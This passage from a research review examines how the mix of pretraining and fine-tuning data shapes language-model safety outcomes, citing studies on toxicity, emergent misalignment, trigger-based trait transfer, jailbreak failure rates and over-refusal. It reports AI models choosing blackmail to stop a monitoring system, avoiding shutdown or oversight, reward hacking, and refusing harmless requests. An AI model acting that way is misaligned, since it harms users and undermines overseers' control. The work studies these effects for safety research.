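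The fitted numbers do not carry over to language models either. With no unsafe training images, the rate was 16.6%. Replacing the part of the model that reads the prompt with one trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%, and training on real photographs raised it to 23.1%. Other classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same model trained without unsafe images, although they agreed on the order of the large datasets.

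Friedrich and colleagues found a different effect of later training than Li and colleagues did. They fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that none of four classifiers flagged as unsafe. The four models from the large datasets kept their order, but their rates rose to 25.3%, 26.6%, 29.9% and 32.2%. The last step, from 5% to 9.6%, now added 2.3 points instead of 0.9, so the curve levelled off less clearly. The other model with 9.6% reached only 30.2%, so the new shape is uncertain. Unlike steering and DPO, which are meant to improve behaviour, this fine-tuning was meant to make images more attractive, so the image results do not test whether safety training would reverse the order.

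### Other sweeps with four or more levels

Political slant is one of the few behaviours researchers have tracked in a language model over many doses of pretraining text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They tested the model every 6,400 articles, up to 64,000, each time after standard post-training in English. For 144 prompts about China, a judge decided whether the new or the original model gave the more pro-government answer.

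After the first 6,400 articles, the new model won almost 80% of these comparisons in Chinese. Since 50% would mean no change and 100% is the maximum, more than half of the possible rise had happened by the first measurement. We can therefore learn little about the steep part of the curve from the other nine doses. A win rate also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it can level off while the answers keep changing. The dose was the cumulative number of articles, not their share of a mixture. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so the content of the scripted articles mattered, not just their language.

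Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, varied the proportion of "junk" posts in a model's training data. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts, then repeated its instruction tuning. The junk posts, which were short and very popular, replaced long posts that nobody had liked or shared. The table gives a risk score for following harmful instructions, from the AdvBench test, and two scores from the TRAIT personality test.

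| Junk share | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% | 68.6 | 39.3 | 21.8 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 90.6 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| 100% | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 |

All three scores barely change up to 20%, and then each makes its largest jump at a different point, so a single threshold for "bad data" would not describe them. Some of the irregularity may be noise, because there is only one model at each share.

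The "junk" category combines short length with popularity, but length had the larger effect on risk. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the AdvBench risk rose from 61.2 with only long posts to 89.8 with only short ones. Selecting by popularity alone raised it from 64.8 to 71.2. A law fitted to the junk share would probably fail on a collection of popular but long posts.

Fine-tuning experiments can also show no change in behaviour at low shares of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. The models began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. An internal feature linked to toxic characters was already more active at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score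 was still zero. A regression on the misalignment score could not have detected this early change.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that student models' use of German rose and then fell as the share of their training data from a German-speaking model increased. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user named Michael, while the original model did the same for other users. The lists contained no German, but a student trained on them could still learn to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues trained students on 30,000 lists, varying the share from the German-speaking copy. When later prompts mentioned Michael, the students answered in German 0% of the time if none of the lists came from that copy, 58.7% if 30% did, and 0% if all did.

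Their explanation is that when all the lists come from the German-speaking copy, the name and the number task always occur together. Training then links German to that task, which does not come up in ordinary conversations. Lists for other users break that link and leave the name as the cue. The same thing happened when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a harmful behaviour, cheating. Each example of cheating had a system prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when all the examples involved cheating, and 15.7% when only 20% did and the rest were normal. They did not test pretraining, where examples would rarely be so uniform.

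### Curve shapes and the formulas they need

No single formula could fit all of these results. The table lists candidate formulas, most of which nobody has yet tested on the behaviour in question.

| Outcome | Shape as the share rises | Formula that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of base models (Li and colleagues) | Rising | Exponential law |
| Toxicity after DPO or steering (Li and colleagues) | U-shaped | Quadratic, or a falling term plus a rising one |
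| Unsafe images (Friedrich and colleagues) | Rising, then level | Exponential law or Hill curve |
| Misalignment after fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) | Flat, then rising | Hill curve with a large n, or a logistic curve |
| German answers to a trigger (Clarke and colleagues) | Rising, then falling | A formula that uses counts |

With only two sources of data, the exponential law cannot fall and then rise as their proportions change. It can therefore describe toxicity before post-training and unsafe images, but not toxicity after DPO, which falls and then rises. A quadratic fitted to the DPO scores has its minimum at about 14% 4chan on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The agreement between the two benchmarks is encouraging, but each fit has three coefficients and only five data points. The quadratic would also rise without limit beyond the tested range,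 whereas the toxicity score cannot exceed 100.

A sum of two exponential terms may fit the U-shape better. One term would fall as toxic text makes the behaviour easier to remove, and the other would rise as the base model becomes more toxic. With a constant, the formula has five coefficients, so it could match the five DPO scores closely even if it were wrong. Testing it would require more shares of toxic data, with repeated runs at each.

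Clarke and colleagues derive their formula from a simple regression model of how training divides the credit between the task and the name:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)).

L is the fraction of the trait that the student picks up, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The constant q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, a dataset of 30,000 poisoned examples gives L = 0.03, while an even split gives 0.83. Because the formula uses counts, doubling both kinds of data changes the prediction even though the shares stay the same. An ordinary mixing law uses only shares, so it could not reproduce this change.

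The range of shares tested matters as much as the formula. After DPO, ToxiGen scores fall almost in a straight line across 4chan shares of 0%, 5% and 10%. A developer who tested only those shares and extended the line would predict a score of 16.3 at 20%, but the measured score was 29.3. To detect the rise, the developer would have needed proxy models trained on a larger share of toxic text than anyone would want for the final model.

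## Experiments on refusal, misaligned choices, honesty and self-description

Most experiments on the outcomes a developer would most like to predict compare only two to four training mixtures. These comparisons can show that the data affects behaviour, and sometimes that a simple formula must be wrong, but they can't show in detail how behaviour changes as the proportions vary.

### Documents about AI and misaligned choices

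Tice and colleagues trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as villains, and replaced these documents, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of others. The last two models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes choice acted badly, and in the other's they acted well.

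The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action would typically help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or escape oversight. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

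| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most convincing result, because the model could not have copied those answers from matching documents. The rise from 45% to 51% is harder to interpret. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. The misalignment documents may have removed a slight preference for the aligned action without creating the opposite preference. They made no difference on the textbook questions.

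With 2,671 questions, the standard error of each rate is about one percentage point, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a six-point rise. But each mixture had only one training run, and another seed might have produced a different gap.

These four results rule out some simple regressions, such as one that treats all text about AI as a single domain. The blocklist's figures put that domain's share at almost zero for the filtered model, about 9% for the unfiltered model, and about 10% for each of the other two. Those last two models chose the misaligned action 51% and 9% of the time, so no function of that share could predict both rates. A developer would need separate domains for text about AI systems that behave well and text about AI systems that behave badly.

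Even with separate domains, alignment documents had a much larger effect than misalignment documents. On the log-odds scale, adding about 1% misalignment documents raised the rate by 0.24, while adding the same amount of alignment documents lowered it by 2.11. A developer who had tested only misalignment documents and assumed that alignment documents would have an equal and opposite effect would have predicted a rate of 39%, when the actual rate was 9%.

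### What post-training changes

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. The benefit of the alignment documents persisted afterwards. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on alignment documents.

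After post-training, the effect of the misalignment documents reversed. With or without that prompt, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, but more often than the model trained with alignment documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as with the 4chan text. Here too, a regression fitted to the base models would predict the wrong direction of effect for the finished assistant.

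Post-training also made the model with alignment documents slightly worse on the test, which covered deception and power-seeking. The team attributes this to the safety examples, which were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests. A model pretrained on the same mixture might therefore do better with different safety examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Midtraining is a late stage of base-model training, usually on more selective data. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of alignment documents, another on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems to teach all three to reason, without any safety training.

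On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on alignment and misalignment documents scored similarly on all but two tests. The model trained on alignment documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misalignment documents did better on a set of difficult ethical trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents. On tasks where the model acts with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

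One explanation OpenAI offers is that both kinds of document make AI safety more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaves. This could explain why their effects were so similar in conversation. If so, a mixing law fitted to the two-option questions would mostly predict how a model responds to situations like those in the documents. A developer who cares about conversations or tool use would have to fit those outcomes separately.

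### Late documents and the cost of a sweep

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic documents had to be present throughout training. In one variant they added about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the run. In another they continued training for a billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic. Both variants kept most of the benefit of the alignment documents. After post-training, the model with continued training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had alignment documents throughout.

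The first of those models had one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens, which made up about 0.09% of its training data over the whole run, compared with 1% for the other. In the base models, later insertion still changed the rate more, so the timing probably matters. A developer who looked only at the shares might conclude that the effect levels off below 0.1%, but that would not explain why less text had a larger effect.

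Whether misalignment documents raised or lowered misalignment also depended on when they were added. Spreading them through the whole run left the finished assistant less misaligned than the unfiltered one, but adding them late raised misalignment in some variants, even after post-training.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Fitting a law for 17 domains with the 54 runs suggested by Chen, Murray and colleagues' rule would therefore take over a million chip-hours, or 45 days on 1,000 chips. Smaller proxy models would need less compute, but they may not be capable enough to answer the questions meaningfully.

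A sweep that varied only the late documents would take far less compute, since all its models could share one pretraining run. A billion tokens of continued training and four billion of supervised fine-tuning take about 1% of the compute of a full run, assuming the same compute per token. Training 54 such models would take roughly 10,000 chip-hours before preference optimisation. The resulting curve would apply only to documents added late.

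### Refusals in the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added refusals to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote text scoring 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. To vary the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, and generated 100 billion tokens of text that discusses harmful subjects with added context and warnings.

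The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard capability tests but a modest increase in over-refusal. A developer cannot use this comparison to decide how many refusals to add, because the method changed several things at once. It filtered the data, rewrote harmful passages, added refusals and moral lessons, and inserted a special marker into harmful text that a search procedure could later use to avoid unsafe answers. Rewriting harmful text as refusals also lowers the share of harmful text while raising the share of refusals, so even testing different amounts of rewriting would not separate their effects.

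Nor does the 8.4% give a refusal rate, since some requests may fail only because a small model writes something useless.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same kinds of data but varied when they were introduced. Four models with 1.7 billion parameters were each trained on 600 billion tokens. One had the safety data from the start, two began with only safe text and switched to the safety data after 20% and 60% of the tokens respectively, and the last had only safe text throughout.

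With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one with only safe text was the least safe. Models that switched partway through were also the safest after instruction tuning. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that had switched at 20% did best. Compliance with harmless requests was slightly higher when the safety data began at 0% or 20%, so more safety data did not appear to increase over-refusal under ordinary sampling.

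*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports that the best time to start using safety data changed when the model generated answers with the search procedure that avoids the harmful-text marker. With that procedure, using safety data from the beginning of pretraining gave the best results, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. The best training schedule for a model could therefore depend on how its developer generates answers.

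### Timing as a variable in the regression

A later start in this experiment also meant less safety data. It was available for 600 billion tokens of training in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. The paper acknowledges this but argues that timing must matter, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because toxicity after preference optimisation also fell and then rose with the share of 4chan text in an experiment that did not vary the timing. The safest amount of refusal data could likewise be an intermediate one. An experimenter could separate the effects of timing and amount by holding the total amount of safety data fixed. For example, a model that first sees safety data 60% of the way through training would need it at 2.5 times the concentration to match the total of a model that sees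 it from the start. If the two models still behaved differently, the amount could not be the reason.

The late-insertion results of Tice and colleagues are better evidence for timing, because there a smaller amount of the same material had a larger effect on the base models. An ordinary mixing law, which uses one share per domain for the whole run, cannot represent this. A simple alternative gives each stage of training its own shares:

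log-odds of the behaviour = a + Σ_s Σ_j b_js r_js.

Here r_js is the share of domain j in stage s, and b_js is the effect of that domain in that stage. If timing did not matter, the coefficients for a domain would be proportional to the number of tokens in each stage. Fitting the formula would test this. The coefficients for misalignment documents could have opposite signs in early and late stages.

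Fitting more coefficients requires more runs. With five domains there are four free shares. Splitting training into three stages raises the number to 12, so a developer would need about three times as many proxy models. The formula also assumes that effects are additive, which is doubtful if early toxic text changes how later training works.

### Midtraining against a few fine-tuning examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to a full grid by varying midtraining and fine-tuning data together. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Midtraining used between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from ordinary text.

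After instruction tuning, every model learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the basic version, the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same ship, so the examples were consistent with following either one. The test used cases where the two favoured different ships. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been midtrained on the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been midtrained on profit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on which documents the model was trained on earlier.

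Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. A law fitted to midtraining data alone would have predicted the same rate of charter-following before and after the replacement. Across three models and a wide range of midtraining amounts, the make-up of the fine-tuning examples affected the choice more than the amount of midtraining did.

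The training method also mattered. In a smaller Gemma model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning without being allowed to reason first.

Using a small model as a proxy for a larger one would not have revealed the effect. Baines and colleagues also tested a model with 4 billion parameters, and its choices did not change with any of the three amounts of midtraining data they tried, up to 50 million tokens.

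In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. Models learned those five fully with or without charter midtraining. For the other two, midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed them from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. The share of text about a rule is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will follow it.

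The ship task is artificial, with fictional rules that the models had no earlier associations with. Refusal is different because pretraining text already contains many refusals and many helpful answers. The 2% result still shows that a developer should keep the post-training data fixed across a swarm and not expect the fitted law to hold if that data changes.

### Dilution, a synthetic language and animal welfare

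Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on data containing different shares of one kind of synthetic document. The documents presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task, as a useful and acceptable way to find those flaws. In the main experiment, half of the data was these documents and the rest was ordinary web text. Training on this mixture raised the model's average misalignment score even before the model had learned to reward hack.

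Misalignment rose slightly when ordinary text made up 90% or 99% of the data, although more ordinary text might be expected to dilute this effect. The total number of documents stayed between 113,000 and 150,000, so the number of synthetic ones fell from about 56,000 to 11,000 and then to 1,500. Either 1,500 synthetic documents were already enough for the full effect, or the score depended on something other than the amount of synthetic text. A regression over this range would have a slope close to zero and would not capture the rise between 0% and 1% synthetic text.

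Nearly all of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a monitoring system. When half the data was synthetic, the score on that scenario rose from about 0 to 0.9. Because the overall score averages ten measures, this change alone raised it by 0.09. Without that scenario, the average was 0.298, close to the original model's 0.265.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained small GPT-2 models on an artificial language. Every task in it has two valid answers, and the researchers simply labelled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained models with 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% misaligned answers, then trained all of them to give the aligned ones. Finally, they fine-tuned each model for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and measured how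 often it gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

After fine-tuning on the easiest task, the rate outside that task stayed between 15% and 18%, whatever the pretraining share. After fine-tuning on the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% as the share increased. A change in the rate on the fine-tuned task did not account for this rise, because the rate outside the task also grew as a proportion of the rate on it, from 20% to 37%. The effect of a pretraining share may therefore depend on how well the model has learned the task, so using one coefficient for all tasks could hide it.

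The language has no harmful content, and the lowest share tested was far above any share a developer would choose for bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues used this language because they think a full sweep with natural language would take too much compute for a single study.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how long the effect of a small set of documents lasts. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked animal welfare with good outcomes, and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. A language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about the treatment of animals.

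| Unrelated training examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial 36-point gap was gone after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning. Part of that gap probably came from the amount of text, since the first copy had 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second had 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effects found by Tice and colleagues lasted much better, and suggest that the order of training may be the reason. They added their documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before instruction tuning and spread them through a full run. The amounts of added text also differed by a factor of about 1,000.

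Documents from different language models also had different effects, even with the same template. Documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be noise. If the difference is real, "synthetic documents about animal welfare" is too broad a domain for a mixing law, because the documents' effect depends on which model wrote them.

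### Honesty

The questions from Tice and colleagues cover deception and sycophancy, but the rates in the table combine these with power-seeking, deliberate underperformance and resistance to changed goals. A data mixture could make a model more deceptive and less power-seeking without changing the combined rate. Choosing an honest action in a fictional scenario is also different from telling a real user the truth.

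OpenAI built the most direct test of honesty in these experiments from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that reliably led models to deceive. Each of the three models wrote the next reply, and another model checked its reasoning for deception. The model trained on documents in which AI systems behave well scored similarly to the one trained on documents in which they behave badly, and neither differed substantially from the model trained without extra documents.

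This is only one comparison, using one type of document in one amount. Because the conversations were selected, they cannot show how often the model deceives in everyday use, and a judge that relies on the model's reasoning may miss deception that the model does not spell out. But unlike TruthfulQA, the test does not count ignorance as dishonesty.

The calibration results from Fan and colleagues and the TruthfulQA scores from Liu and colleagues cover only parts of honesty. None of these experiments measured how often a model misleads users when the same kind of data makes up different shares of its pretraining mix. A developer would need at least those measurements, at several shares, to fit a curve.

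### Self-description

Tice and colleagues also gave their models the TRAIT personality questionnaire. In an early version of the experiment, the model trained on alignment documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the one trained on misalignment documents. The documents did not mention personality tests, so their influence may extend beyond the choices they describe. But in that version the model's other training data had also been filtered, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

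OpenAI asked its models 150 questions about their goals, preferences and behaviour, and checked the answers for signs of misalignment. Here too, the copies trained on alignment and misalignment documents scored about the same. The two results may not conflict, because the second set of models had gone through reinforcement learning and answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

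Self-description can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In the ship experiment, the 164 conflicting examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues found that, when asked, both versions of the model still described the charter's rules correctly, and the two stated a preference for following rules over making a profit at roughly the same rate. A regression fitted to those answers would have predicted almost no difference between the two versions' behaviour.

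Jose and Stastny found the opposite mismatch, in which a model's stated attitudes changed but its behaviour did not change as expected. After training on the documents about reward hacking, their model described reward hacking favourably, even when a second model argued against it. If the model really saw reward hacking as acceptable, learning to do it should not have made the model misbehave elsewhere. But reinforcement learning that taught reward hacking raised its misalignment score, excluding the blackmail scenario, from 0.298 to 0.432. The same kind of training raised the original model's score only from 0.265 to 0.298.

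Documents did change later behaviour when they created a new association. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that reward hack also judge actions by their consequences. The documents alone had little effect on the model's ethical reasoning, but after the model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it appealed to consequences much more often. A survey of its ethical views before the reinforcement learning would have given almost no sign of this change.

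## Repeated runs: how much of a refusal rate the data decides

Tice and colleagues trained one model on each mixture, as did most of the researchers who measured refusal, honesty or self-description. If one mixture gives a refusal rate of 70% and another gives 74%, the difference may come from the data, or a second run on the first mixture might also have given 74%. A mixing law can predict only the part of the difference that comes from the data. Measuring that part takes several full pretraining runs on the same data, each followed by the same post-training.

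### Which prompts a model fails on

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used the public models from DataDecide, which include three pretraining runs with different seeds for each of 25 corpora, or recipes. They post-trained each of the 75 base models twice on the same data, which included safety examples, and changed only the order of the examples. This gave them 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered 3,212 harmful prompts, all worded to get around a model's safeguards, 20 times each. A judge model called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not, and a model's failure rate is the share of its answers that were not refusals.

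For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the two models' failure rates on individual prompts and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The correlations for the three kinds of pair fell in this order in all 25 recipes. Knowing a model's recipe therefore helps little in predicting which prompts it will fail on, beyond what is true of all these models. The failure rates still contain some information about the data. Chang and colleagues used these rates alone to match models from held-out runs to their recipes,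 and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, where guessing would give two.

Giving every proxy model the same seed would probably not remove this noise. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. After post-training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, compared with 0.814 for models pretrained with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, so the weights already differed slightly after the first training step, and these differences grew as training continued.

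### How often a model fails

The recipe matters more for the average failure rate. Chang and colleagues corrected each model's average for the judge's errors and divided the between-model variance into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The shares are the same for refusal rates, since a refusal rate is one minus a failure rate.

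These results are consistent with the correlations, because a correlation does not depend on the models' average rates. Suppose model A fails on three prompts 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and model B fails 20%, 60% and 100% of the time. Their correlation is 1, but B's average is ten points higher. Model C, with rates of 50%, 10% and 90%, has the same average as A but a correlation of only 0.5 with it. A new pretraining run mostly reshuffles the rates among prompts, as with C, and over thousands of prompts the increases and decreases largely cancel. A new recipe adds little reshuffling, but it can raise or lower the rates on many prompts together.

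The interval for the recipe's share is so wide partly because one recipe is unusual. It keeps only the top 3% of its web documents, as ranked by a classifier for educational content, and its models failed 66.4% of the time by the judge's labels, compared with 57.6% for the next highest recipe. If we exclude it and assume that the other two variances stay the same, the recipe's share calculated from the published averages is roughly 28%, down from 51% on the same uncorrected labels.

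The shares also depend on the judge and the prompts. These are all based on uncorrected labels.

| Prompts | Judge | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worded to get around safeguards | WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Worded to get around safeguards | Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests | WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests | WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

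The data in these recipes had little effect on how often a model refused a harmless request, so over-refusal is hard to predict from the recipe. In the last row, the interval for the recipe's share runs from 0% to 30%, and the interval for the pretraining run's share from 50% to 89%.

### The highest R² a mixture regression can reach

These shares limit how well any regression on the data can do. If a model's measured rate is an overall average plus independent effects from the recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed, a perfect regression would predict the recipe's effect exactly but could not predict the other two, which are random. Its R² on new models would equal the recipe's share of the variance, about 0.49. The correlation between predicted and measured rates could be at most 0.70, far below the 0.97 that RegMix reached when it ranked mixtures by loss.

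Averaging over repeated runs raises the limit. With *a* pretraining runs per recipe and *b* post-training seeds for each run, it becomes

R²_max = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.32/a + 0.19/(ab)).

The limit is 0.78 with three pretraining runs and two post-training seeds for each. With only one pretraining run, it cannot exceed about 0.60, however many times the developer repeats post-training.

Both numbers are rough. The limit for three runs and two seeds would be about 0.33 if the recipe's true share were 12%, and about 0.90 if it were 70%, with the rest divided between runs and seeds in the same ratio as before. The calculation also assumes that the rates vary by chance by the same amount in every recipe.

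An R² above the limit usually means that the developer calculated it on the runs used to fit the regression, which can match the noise in those runs if it has many coefficients. A low R² may still be a good result. When the limit is 49%, a regression that explains 45% of the variation in single runs has captured nearly all the variation that comes from the data.

The limit also depends on how different the mixtures are. If the failure rate varied half as much across a swarm's mixtures as it did across these recipes, the data's share would be about 19%. Run-to-run noise of a few points would hardly obscure a larger effect, such as the one Tice and colleagues found, where alignment documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices, measured after post-training, from 34% to 9%.

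Most of the 25 recipes differ in more than their proportions, so a regression on proportions could reach even the limit of 0.49 only if the proportions also captured those other differences. Five of the recipes, however, form a small sweep from Dolma to another collection, DCLM-Baseline.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Failure rate by the judge's labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54.5% |
| 25% | 52.3% |
| 50% | 52.1% |
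| 75% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 48.7% |

Each figure is an average over six models and has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A straight line through the figures falls by 4.4 points from one end to the other, with a standard error of about 2.3. This suggests that the mixture has an effect but does not establish it. Removing Reddit posts, code or instruction data from Dolma each changed the failure rate by less than four points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5.

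The choice of safety data in post-training had a much larger effect. When Chang and colleagues post-trained the DCLM-Baseline models again with different public safety data, the models' failure rate dropped from 49% to 25%. For the equal blend of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, it dropped from 52% to 38%. The gap between these two recipes grew from about 3 points to 13. If differences between recipes generally grow like this, the limit on R² would be higher with the second set of safety data.

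### Seed effects on other behaviours

A similar pattern on harmless requests appears in fine-tuning. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two fine-tuning seeds of Qwen3-8B under three data recipes. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between the seeds, but over-refusal on one benchmark differed by as much as 8 points.

Repeating only the later stages of training can make a result look more certain than it is. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained Olmo 2 model and continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or text about safety. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two versions refused about equally often. Preference optimisation on general data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 points in the safety version. Across three post-training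 seeds, this 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9. But both versions began from the same checkpoint, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the difference would vary between full pretraining runs.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering the same choice differently when it is framed as a gain rather than a loss. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data, with three seeds for every combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Changing the seed affected biases slightly more than it affected factual knowledge. The two pretrained models differ in design as well as data, and each came from a single pretraining run, so the results don't separate the effect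 of the pretraining data from the effects of design and chance.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared full pretraining runs from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. In the refusal results, too, the average was steadier than the list of prompts refused. Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to small and poorly made tests. If they are right, writing a better test would help more than repeating the training runs.

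Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, were clear outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in training loss. One such run in a small swarm could noticeably skew a regression, so it makes sense to check the loss curves before fitting.

The random seed can also determine whether a behaviour seems to appear at all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Classifying results by significance can exaggerate the difference between seeds, though. Llama 3.1 70B became more misaligned with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale, but only the larger increase was significant. A regression on the scores would preserve the sizes of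 these increases, which a count of misaligned models would discard.

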